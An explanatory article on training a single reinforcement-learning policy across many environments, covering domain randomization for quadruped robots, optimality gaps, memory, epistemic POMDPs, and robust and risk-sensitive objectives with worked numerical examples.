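# One learned policy for many environments: the trade-off between robustness and optimality

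## Training one policy on many environments

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, a formula scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to make robots walk and handle objects, and AI developers use it to train language models. Both groups rarely know exactly which environment the finished controller will operate in, so they often train one controller on many environments at once. That controller usually does somewhat worse in each environment than one trained only for that environment, because it applies one rule in conditions that call for different behavior.

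### A walking robot

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained several controllers for Unitree's A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. All the training took place in a physics simulator because a robot still learning to walk falls often and damages itself. A hundred times a second, their simplest controller, "Robust", receives 30 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, which feet touch the ground) and its own previous command, and returns target angles for the 12 motors. Its score at each step rises with forward speed, up to 0.35 meters per second, and falls with jerky motion, wasted work, hard footfalls and slipping feet. Each attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot sinks too low or tips too far.

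Those 30 numbers don't include three important factors: how slippery the floor is, how much weight the robot carries, and how strongly its motors respond. Nobody can fix these in advance for a robot that may walk from concrete onto mud with a load on its back, so Kumar and colleagues varied them in the simulator. They varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the payload from 0 to 6 kg, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal.

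### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the past information relevant to the future. Lee (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a raw sensor reading need not have this property. The A1's readings lack it because the same posture and command lead to a different next state on a wet floor than on a dry one.

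A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. In current practice it is usually a neural network, and during training it picks its actions partly at random so that it tries alternatives. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The return V(π) is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, averaged over chance. (Many formulas also give later rewards less weight, which changes nothing below.)

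Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The algorithm runs the current policy for many episodes, records the total reward G of each, and nudges the network's parameters so that the actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable:

∇V(π) = E[ G × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, E is an average over episodes, and each ∇ log π term is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the action the policy took. Lee's derivation shows that the transition rule drops out of the right-hand side because it does not depend on the policy's parameters. The algorithm therefore has to run the simulator but does not need to differentiate it.

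The raw estimate is noisy, so most implementations train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and reinforce actions by how far the outcome beat the prediction. Kumar and colleagues used a common algorithm of this type, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also removes the incentive to move the policy far from the version that gathered the data. They trained their main policy for 1.2 billion simulated time steps, or roughly 140 days of continuous walking at 100 time steps a second, which took about a day on an ordinary desktop computer.

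### A family of problems and an average

Walking is a single MDP once the friction, payload and motor strength have definite values. Changing those values gives a different MDP, with the same states and actions but another transition rule. The list of values is the context, c, and the contexts together define a family of MDPs. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call such a family a contextual MDP in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and trace the formalism to Hallak and colleagues (2015). By definition, the context changes only between episodes. The policy may or may not observe the context, and the Robust controller does not.

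Each context gives one condition that the policy must handle, and V_c(π) is the return of policy π in condition c. Before each training episode the simulator draws c from a training distribution p. The usual objective is the average return over those draws:

J(π) = E over c of V_c(π)

The weights in this average are the frequencies in p. If slippery floors make up 5% of the draws, a policy that loses 10 points of return on them and gains 1 point everywhere else raises J by 0.45, so it is the better policy by this objective. Other objectives, such as the return in the worst condition, weight the conditions differently.

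### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy on such a family by redrawing the simulator's parameters at random. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. Engineers build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it against measurements. They then choose which parameters to vary and over what ranges. During training, the simulator draws new values for each episode, and the algorithm updates the policy to increase its average return. In the basic version, the finished policy runs on the real machine with no further training.

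The main reason to train a policy on many environments is that simulators are inaccurate. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal, 2026) explains that simulated mass, friction and motor behavior are always approximations, and that a policy trained on a single set of them tends to fail on hardware. Learned policies can also exploit quirks of a simulator to produce motions that no real robot could perform. If a policy is trained on a range of simulated robots, the real robot is more likely to fall within that range.

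He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, trace the visual form of the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the simulated physics instead. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the delay between actions. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials,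 and a network with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded in 89% of 28. With so few trials, the size of the difference between the two randomized policies is uncertain, but chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of the policy trained without randomization.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with one source of variation removed at a time. The success rate of the policy with memory on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% when the delay between actions was fixed, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. Fixing the friction of the puck (48%) or the mass of the links (64%) hurt less, so the obvious physical quantities are not always the ones that most need varying.

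The procedure has since become routine. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, train 8,192 simulated robots in parallel. What has not become routine is the choice of ranges, even among studies of four-legged robots:

| Study | Friction coefficient | Added mass (kg) | Motor strength (× normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0 to 6 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
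| Wu and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Pal and colleagues | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0 to 3 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the robots and their uses. Much of the rest comes from judgment, which affects performance. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained simulated walking and hopping robots in one physics simulator and tested them in a second, which stood in for the real world. Replacing a reasonable default training distribution with one chosen by an optimizer raised performance in the second simulator by an average of 80% for the walker and 102% for the hopper.

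Randomization also does not replace a decent model. He and Xu cite 2018 work on a legged robot where randomization alone was not enough, and the engineers had to improve their model of the motors before randomizing what remained uncertain. A policy trained this way is also not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the ranges it trained on.

### Physics, tasks and contingencies

Friction and payload are physical parameters that affect the transition rule but not the reward formula. The policy usually cannot observe them, so it must infer them or act without knowing them.

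Tasks can also differ in what earns reward. In the puck experiment, each episode had its own target position on the table, and Peng and colleagues gave that position to the policy as an input. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) treats learning with many goals and transfer from simulation to reality as special cases of the same contextual MDP, and *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) likewise allows the context to alter either the dynamics or the reward. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the context. The model can read it from the start, and it determines which answers earn reward. A policy that can read its context could in principle behave like a different specialist in each condition, so missing information would not explain any shortfall.

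In many applications, the policy is given some information directly and has to infer the rest. A self-driving car is given its destination, but it has to estimate the road's grip from how the car responds. Kirk and colleagues put both the destination and the grip into one context.

Contingencies are faults or events that occur during operation, such as a shove, a dead motor or the loss of a power line. In *KiRAS* (2026), a study of a small four-legged robot, the simulator sets a fixed context by altering the robot's mass at the start of an episode. It then adds contingencies by pushing the robot every 5 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 0.1 meters per second. *MorFiC* (2026) uses rarer and harder pushes, up to 1 meter per second every 15 seconds, in episodes of about 20 seconds.

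A contingency changes something mid-episode, so it does not fit the definition of a context, which stays fixed throughout an episode. We can instead put the event into the transition rule, which gives a single MDP in which pushes sometimes happen. We can also let c stand for the whole schedule of events ("this line fails at noon"), which is fixed from the start even though the policy cannot observe it. Kirk and colleagues prefer to leave ordinary chance out of the context because nobody controls it in the real world. For a power grid, the schedule is often more useful because an operator wants to know the return under each particular fault, not only the average.

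Engineers don't always follow the definition's requirement that parameters stay fixed for the whole episode. Peng and colleagues did keep masses and friction fixed, but Pal and colleagues redrew their parameters every 6 to 8 seconds. Kumar and colleagues redrew theirs with probability 0.004 at each step, or about four times in a full-length episode, as if the robot had moved onto a new floor with a new load each time.

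### The optimality gap

Write V*_c for the highest return that any policy could achieve in condition c, including a policy built for c alone. The optimality gap of a policy π in that condition is

V*_c − V_c(π)

It is never negative, and is zero only if π does as well in c as the best specialist could. Chen and colleagues use this quantity, with the real world as the condition, to measure how well a policy transfers from simulation.

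A policy can have a larger optimality gap in the environment where it gets the higher return. Suppose the best possible return is 10 on a dry floor and 4 on ice, and one policy gets 8 and 3.5. Its return is lower on ice, which is hard for any policy, but its gap is 2 on the dry floor and only 0.5 on ice. The optimality gap also differs from what Kirk and colleagues call the generalization gap, which is the return in the training conditions minus the return in the test conditions. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a generalization gap of zero, since it is equally bad in both, but a large optimality gap.

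In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, the Robust controller completed 62.4% of its test episodes and walked 1.13 meters on average. Their "Expert" controller, which receives an encoding of the true friction, payload and motor strength, completed 76.2% and walked 1.35 meters. They describe the Robust controller's behavior as very conservative. Lee likewise warns that a policy trained with broad randomization may settle on actions that are safe across the whole range, and so move cautiously even on a robot with normal parameters. The Expert is itself one policy trained on all conditions, and specialists might beat it, so the average gap in reward between the Robust controller and specialists is at least as large as the difference between these two controllers.

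Averaged over the training distribution, the gap splits into two parts. Let J_max be the highest average return that any policy could reach with the same observations as π. Then

average gap = (E over c of V*_c − J_max) + (J_max − J(π))

Training cannot remove the first bracket, because it is the return lost by having one policy serve every condition with the information available. The second bracket is the additional return that a better single policy would have collected, perhaps because this policy's network was too small or its training went badly in some conditions. For any policy of this kind, we can then ask how much of the gap is unavoidable and how much comes from training.

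A policy trained on many environments may perform worse than one that knows its condition in advance, either because it lacks that information or because training didn't find the best policy. These causes call for different remedies, but the evidence often doesn't separate them. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average return, so any gap in their analysis comes from not knowing the condition. Kumar and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two causes, because the Expert has information that the Robust controller lacks, and that information may also have made the Expert easier to train.

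## Why one policy is rarely the best in every environment

Even perfect training cannot always make up for missing information, as a made-up example shows.

### A robot on an unseen floor

A robot has to cross a floor that is either dry or icy. It cannot tell which, and it must pick one speed for the whole crossing. Its return depends on both the speed and the floor:

| Speed | Return on a dry floor | Return on ice | Average at equal odds |
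|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At equal odds, medium speed has the highest average return, although it isn't the best choice on either floor. Its optimality gap is 2 on the dry floor (10 − 8) and 1 on ice (6 − 5). More training cannot remove these gaps, because no other speed does better on average. Picking a speed at random doesn't help either, since the result is a weighted average of the numbers in the last column. A robot that could see the floor would go fast on the dry floor and slowly on ice, and would average 8 points per crossing, 1.5 more than medium speed.

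The probability of ice determines which speed is best on average, and therefore on which floors performance is lost. Medium speed has the highest average when that probability is between 2/7 (about 29%) and 2/3. If only 20% of floors are icy, fast is best on average, with a gap of zero on dry floors and 6 on ice. An objective other than the average can favor a different speed at the same probability.

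### When one policy can be optimal everywhere

This conflict does not arise when a single policy is optimal in every training and test environment, because that policy matches all the specialists. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed this condition as a rule for designing benchmarks.

In image classification, a single function can minimize both the error on every picture and the average error, because each picture has only one correct label, such as "dog" or "cat". In reinforcement learning, whether one policy can be best in every environment depends on what varies between the environments and what the policy observes.

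Random textures don't prevent one policy from being optimal in every environment, because a game character should make the same jump whatever the background looks like. The same can be true of random seeds. Irpan and Song discuss simulated robots whose only source of randomness is the starting position. Each seed produces a separate environment, but a policy that acts optimally from every starting position is optimal for every seed.

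A single policy may not be optimal in every environment if it can't observe how their physics differ. In many simulated robot tasks, the policy observes only the positions and velocities of the joints. Gravity and friction affect acceleration, which a single observation of this kind doesn't reveal. A policy without memory must therefore respond to the same observation in the same way under low and high gravity, even if the best commands differ. When they do, even the policy with the highest average return isn't optimal in each environment.

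Irpan and Song's most direct fix is to add the hidden parameters to the observation, so that the policy can act as the specialist for its current environment. In the robot example, the rule "fast if dry, slow if icy" earns 10 on the dry floor and 6 on the icy one, the best possible return on each. Irpan and Song call this fix impractical, but a policy can sometimes infer the parameters from its recent observations and actions.

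### The cost of compromise and the training shortfall

The split of the average gap into an unavoidable part and a part due to training also works within a single condition c. Let π* be the best policy for the chosen objective, among all policies with the same information as the trained policy π. Then

V*_c − V_c(π) = [V*_c − V_c(π*)] + [V_c(π*) − V_c(π)]

The loss from compromise, V*_c − V_c(π*), is how much even the best single policy, π*, loses in condition c, and it is never negative. The training shortfall, V_c(π*) − V_c(π), is the further loss that occurs because training found π instead of π*.

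The training shortfall can be negative in some conditions. Suppose the odds of ice are equal and training settles on slow speed instead of medium. On the dry floor, the gap is 4, made up of a cost of compromise of 2 and a training shortfall of 2. On ice, the cost of compromise is 1 and the training shortfall is −1, so the gap is 0. A small gap in one condition therefore doesn't prove that training went well. Better training would switch the robot to medium speed, which would raise its average return by 0.5 but lower its return on ice by 1. When the objective is the average return, the shortfall cannot be negative on average over the training distribution.

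Proofs that training finds π* exist only for simple cases. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy-gradient method reaches the controller with the lowest average cost over a sample of linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard model in control theory. The systems must be sufficiently alike, and the method must start from a controller that stabilizes all of them and has an average cost no more than eight times the lowest possible. Neural-network policies for walking robots have no comparable guarantee.

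### How memory reduces the cost of compromise

The robot can do much better if it crosses the same floor repeatedly and remembers the results. Suppose an episode consists of 100 crossings, and the robot observes its return after each one. Without memory, its best option is to go at medium speed every time, which on average earns 150 points fewer than a robot that can see the floor. With memory, it can make the first crossing at medium speed, tell from the return (8 or 5) which floor it is on, and then switch to the best speed. It then loses an average of only 1.5 points over the whole episode. A slow first crossing wouldn't identify the floor, because the return is 6 on both.

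Chen and colleagues analyze the general case by modeling domain randomization as a latent MDP. At the start of each episode, one of M simulators is chosen at random, and the policy acts in it for H steps without observing which one it is. The policy can use everything it has observed so far in the episode, and no policy can lose more than H. They assume that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly and that training is ideal, so the policy's training shortfall is zero. They also assume that in every simulator, suitable actions can take the policy from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

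They prove upper bounds on the gap in the real world for three kinds of simulator family:

| Family of simulators | Bound on the gap, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| M simulators, each pair clearly different somewhere | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M simulators, some perhaps nearly identical | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many, with returns that vary smoothly near the real world | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

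S is the number of states. Two simulators are clearly different if, for at least one state and action, their probabilities for the next state differ by a total of at least δ. If every two simulators in a family are clearly different, the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened this to the logarithm of H. If some simulators are nearly identical, the gap can grow like √H, but the loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer.

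For infinite families, d and N measure how complex the family is, and L limits how fast the return changes with distance from the real world. The important quantity is ν, the probability that an environment drawn in training is within distance ε of the real world. The main term is divided by ν, so the guarantee is weak if the training distribution rarely produces environments close to the real one.

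The proofs bound the best average policy's loss without describing what that policy does. For clearly different simulators, Chen and colleagues construct a simpler policy that tries the actions on which the simulators disagree, eliminates simulators until one is left, and then follows the specialist for that one. If this policy loses at most C in every simulator, the best average policy loses at most C on average, so its losses across all M simulators add up to at most MC. No loss is negative, so it loses at most MC in any one simulator. When simulators may be too similar to tell apart, the constructed policy acts on the most promising simulator that is still consistent with the data.

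These results depend on memory. Without it, a policy cannot use what happened earlier in the episode to identify its simulator, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, even one with memory, there is a family of M simulators that includes one where the policy loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

The bounds show how the gap grows, but give little information about its size on a real robot. With 10 simulators, D = 10 and a constant factor of 1, the √H bound is smaller than the trivial limit of H only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps. Episodes for the walking robot of Kumar and colleagues last at most 1,000 steps.

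Memory also cannot help if the policy's first mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues' example amounts to a choice among M identical-looking doors. Behind one door, the policy collects a reward at almost every remaining step, and behind the others it gets nothing and cannot leave. The good door is different in each simulator, so any guess is wrong in all but one of them. The policy discovers a wrong guess only after it is trapped, so its expected loss is nearly the whole return.

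According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds of this kind all require a finite number of actions, whereas robot commands usually vary continuously. Fujinami and colleagues give small examples with continuous commands. In one, a number x measures how far a system is from its target, u is the command, and

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t

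where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the error grows by 10% per step, and if a is negative it also changes sign each time. A controller that knows a can remove the error in one step. A linear controller without memory, u = kx, stabilizes the system only if |a + k| < 1. That requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 if a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a = −1.1. The ranges don't overlap, so whatever k is, the error grows without limit in at least one of the two systems.

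Remembering one past value fixes this, since the rule u_t = −0.21 x_{t−1} stabilizes both systems. The sign of a cancels over two steps because 1.1² and (−1.1)² are both 1.21, so the previous error predicts the direction of the next one in either system. Memory can therefore help even if the controller never identifies which system it is controlling.

A controller can need more memory when the environments vary more. Fujinami and colleagues sampled 10 upright pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, and the average cost fell substantially only when the controller used the five most recent states. In another family of environments, a command moves the system in one of two directions, and the controller isn't told which. No linear controller can stabilize both versions, however much memory it has. A nonlinear controller could issue a test command and observe which way the system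 moves.

### Visible contexts that are unfamiliar

An agent can see its context fully and still be uncertain which action is right if it trained on too few contexts. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure, or it can peek through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time. Following the map is optimal in all the training zoos because the robot can learn to read their maps perfectly, but it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking is suboptimal in every training zoo.

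Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar problem on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images in 10 categories. The policy sees an image and guesses its category until it is right, up to 20 times, and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained a policy on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. On a new image, this policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. A policy that has learned the training images gets them right on the first guess, so training does not teach it to try another category after a wrong guess.

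Two variants performed equally well on the training images and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried each category in turn, from most to least likely.

The second guess can make a large difference to the score. Suppose that, given the training data, an unfamiliar image is a shirt with 80% probability and a coat with 20%. Always guessing "shirt" loses 4 points on average, because there is a 20% chance that all 20 guesses are wrong. Elimination, which guesses "coat" if "shirt" is wrong, loses 0.2 points on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory chooses each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here it would guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, and lose about 0.8 points on average.

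They call the general problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the policy sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to the limits of knowledge. The definition starts from a prior probability for each possible environment m and updates it on the training evidence D, which gives a posterior P(m | D). At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment from the posterior, and the policy acts in it without observing which one it is. Each m is a complete set of rules for all contexts, such as one possible way of matching images to categories. Their Proposition 5.1 says that a policy's return in this problem equals its expected return at test time:

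J_epistemic(π) = E over m ~ P(m | D) of J_m(π)

If the prior is correct, the best policy for new contexts is by definition the one with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP. This policy may not be optimal in the training contexts. Mathematically, this is the same kind of problem as Chen and colleagues' latent MDP, except that the uncertainty comes from limited training data rather than hidden physics.

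A policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still be a bad choice. To illustrate one of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs with numbers, suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 points per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability, yet it loses 1.01 points per step on average. Flipping a coin between this action and one that earns nothing loses half as much.

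The policy that does best on average across environments may also not be optimal in any of them. In another proof, one action earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. If the two environments are equally likely, the best policy without memory always takes the third action, although a policy specialized for either environment would never take it. Medium speed is the same kind of choice for the robot.

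### Training a policy for unfamiliar contexts

It is hard to compute a posterior over environments when the observations are images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate one with an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). In their experiments, it works as follows:

1. Draw four random samples of the training levels, with replacement. The samples overlap but differ, and each stands in for one environment drawn from the posterior.
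2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO.
3. During training, penalize each policy for differing from a combined policy. To form the combined policy, take the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescale these numbers so that they add up to 1.
4. Use the combined policy at test time.

Suppose there are two policies and the only actions are going left and going right. If one policy goes left with 90% probability and the other with 20%, the highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right. After these are rescaled to sum to one, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. If both policies go left with 90% probability, so does the combined policy. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, and they are more likely to disagree in unfamiliar levels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness everywhere,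 regardless of uncertainty, can be almost as bad as acting completely at random.

The penalty matters because four policies that each do well on their own levels may be impossible to combine. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy's average return across the sampled environments is at least the average return of the individual policies, each in its own environment, minus a term that grows as the policies disagree more.

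LEEP and PPO were compared on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The policies trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. With the same total amount of training experience, LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When only 50 levels of Maze were available, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

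Further tests on Maze and Heist suggest that the penalty and the way the policies are combined both contribute to the gain. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the probabilities was worse than taking the highest. The evidence is narrow, because Ghosh and colleagues chose four games in which earlier work had found a large difference between training and test returns. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can hedge between actions but can't rule out actions that have already failed.

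Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, study policies trained on a fixed dataset, with no more data collected before deployment. Most methods for this problem discourage actions that the data do not cover. Ni and colleagues instead fit a group of models to the data, treat them as samples from the posterior, and train a policy with memory to maximize its average return across them.

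Their simplest test has two slot machines and 100 plays. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays that machine. The policy with memory briefly tries the other machine, then settles on whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the cautious policy if the unknown machine is worse, and much more if that machine is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, their full method, NEUBAY, was about as good as the leading cautious methods overall and set new records on seven. It did best on poor datasets, because these are more likely to lack the best actions.

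Another approach is to create more training contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* estimates how small changes in the context would alter the transitions and rewards, and uses the estimates to generate data for nearby contexts. The method requires the environment to change smoothly with the context, so it suits friction or mass better than zoo maps, where a small change in the drawing can point to a different enclosure.

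### When the gap is zero or negligible

Compromise causes no loss in performance when one policy is optimal in every condition. This happens if the differences between conditions do not affect the best action, or if the policy can observe the context and act as the right specialist for it. The training shortfall may remain in both cases. For example, the zookeeper's map always shows the right enclosure, but a robot that trained in only a few zoos may misread it.

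A compromise policy also loses little return when the conditions are very similar, because even a policy trained for one condition then works well in all of them. If no policy's return differs by more than ε between any two conditions, a specialist for one condition has a gap of at most 2ε in any other. The change of condition can lower the specialist's return by at most ε and raise a competing policy's return by at most ε.

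Even if the conditions differ a lot, the loss can be negligible over a long episode, as long as the policy can recognize its condition quickly and recover from early mistakes. The robot that makes 100 crossings and remembers its first loses 1.5 points out of an average of 800, or about 0.2%, because it can't see the floor. A robot that crosses only once loses the same 1.5 points, which is 19% of the 8 it could have scored.

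## How the training objective divides the loss among conditions

The best single speed for the robot on the unseen floor depends on the objective. Suppose that 90% of floors are now dry and 10% are icy, and that the robot must still choose one fixed speed without seeing the floor. As before, fast returns 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, medium returns 8 and 5, and slow returns 6 on both. Four common objectives rank the speeds differently:

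| Objective | Fast | Medium | Slow | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | Fast |
| Worst case (lowest return on any floor) | 0 | 5 | 6 | Slow |
| CVaR (average over the worst 20% of crossings) | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | Medium |
| Minimax regret (largest optimality gap; lower is better) | 6 | 2 | 4 | Medium |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) here is the average score over the worst 20% of crossings. For fast and medium speed, these are the 10% on ice and an equal number on dry floors, so fast scores (0 + 10)/2 = 5 and medium scores (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5.

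Maximizing the average return produces a fast robot that loses nothing on dry floors and 6 points on ice. The worst-case objective produces a slow robot that loses 4 points on dry floors and nothing on ice. CVaR or minimax regret produces a medium-speed robot that loses 2 points on dry floors and 1 on ice.

Picking the speed at random can reduce the largest gap a little further. If the robot goes fast one time in seven and at medium speed otherwise, its expected gap is 12/7, or about 1.7, on both floors. Randomizing doesn't help with the worst-case objective, because no speed earns more than 6 on ice.

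### The objectives as different odds

For a policy π, the four quantities are

- average return: Σ_c p(c) V_c(π)
- worst case: min_c V_c(π)
- CVaR at level α: min_q Σ_c q(c) V_c(π), where the weights q add up to 1 and q(c) ≤ p(c)/α
- largest gap: max_c [V*_c − V_c(π)]

Training maximizes one of the first three or minimizes the last. CVaR replaces the true probabilities p with the least favorable weights q that give no condition more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 20%, ice can count for up to five times its 10% share, or 50%, so the CVaR scores are the average returns at equal odds of ice and dry floors.

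The other choices also give the best average result at particular proportions of icy floors. Slow speed does so when more than two-thirds of floors are icy, and the random mixture of fast and medium does so when exactly 2/7 are, because the two speeds then tie. Changing the objective can therefore have the same effect as changing how often each condition appears in training.

As the level α increases, CVaR moves from the worst case to the average. In the example, slow is best for α below 15%, medium between 15% and 35%, and fast above 35%.

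The worst-case and minimax-regret objectives don't depend on how likely each condition is. If only one floor in a million were icy, the worst-case objective would still lead to slow speed and minimax regret to medium speed, while the average and the 20% CVaR would both lead to fast speed. Ignoring probabilities is useful when nobody knows them, but it can sacrifice a lot of performance in common conditions when a harmful condition is known to be very rare.

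### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process applies the worst-case objective to uncertain dynamics. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition rules, such as all rules whose probabilities lie within 0.05 of estimates from data. The problem is then

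max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P)

where R(π, P) is the return of policy π under the transition rule P. Researchers often describe this as a game in which an opponent called "nature" sees the policy and picks the dynamics that are worst for it.

When the dynamics are known, the standard method is to solve the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation uses the lowest average that the uncertainty set allows. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use this form:

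V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_{s'} P(s') V(s') ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state s', and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, 100 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size.

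### Why rectangular uncertainty makes policies cautious

The robust Bellman equation gives the true worst case only if the dynamics in each state can vary independently of the dynamics in other states. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular. The set is s-rectangular if the dynamics can vary independently across states, and (s, a)-rectangular if they can also vary independently across the actions within each state.

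Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. Without it, even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on all such problems. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that a fast method could also decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every node exactly once, a well-known hard problem.

However, a rectangular set can include combinations that never occur. Suppose a drone flies to a customer and back in a steady wind. It needs 15 minutes against the wind and 8 minutes with it, so the round trip always takes 23 minutes. If the set lets the wind differ between legs, the worst case is a headwind both ways, which takes 30 minutes. With a 25-minute battery, a robust policy would not attempt the trip, even though it is possible in any steady wind. Similarly, a walking robot's floor has one friction coefficient, but a rectangular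 set could include cases where the floor is slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever its foot should slide.

Rectangular sets can also remove the benefit of memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two buttons, unknown in advance, leads to a reward and the other to nothing. Without memory, the best worst-case policy is to press a random button each time, which succeeds half the time. A policy with memory can try one button and use the result to choose correctly from then on.

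Now suppose the set of possible environments also includes every mixture of these two possibilities. In one mixture, each button works half the time, which makes memory useless. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if a rectangular set is closed and contains all mixtures of its members, some policy without memory achieves the highest possible worst-case return. Sets defined by a maximum distance from an estimate usually meet these requirements. The worst-case objective then gives a designer no reason to build a policy that identifies its condition, although such a policy might do much better in most conditions.

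### Training on the worst episodes

Solving the robust Bellman equation state by state is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and velocities. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two common ways to train neural-network policies for robustness. One varies the parameters of a simulator, and the other trains against an adversary that disturbs the policy.

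Domain randomization belongs to the first group, which aims for a high average reward across conditions. EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2017) varies the environment parameters in the same way but aims for a high conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst episodes. After each batch of randomized episodes, it keeps only those with the lowest total rewards, such as the worst 10%, and updates the policy to increase its reward on them.

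If training keeps only the worst 10% of episodes, a policy that falls mainly on slippery floors learns mostly from episodes on those floors. As it improves there, episodes from other conditions enter the worst 10%. Each update discards the other 90% of the simulated episodes, so it has less data to learn from.

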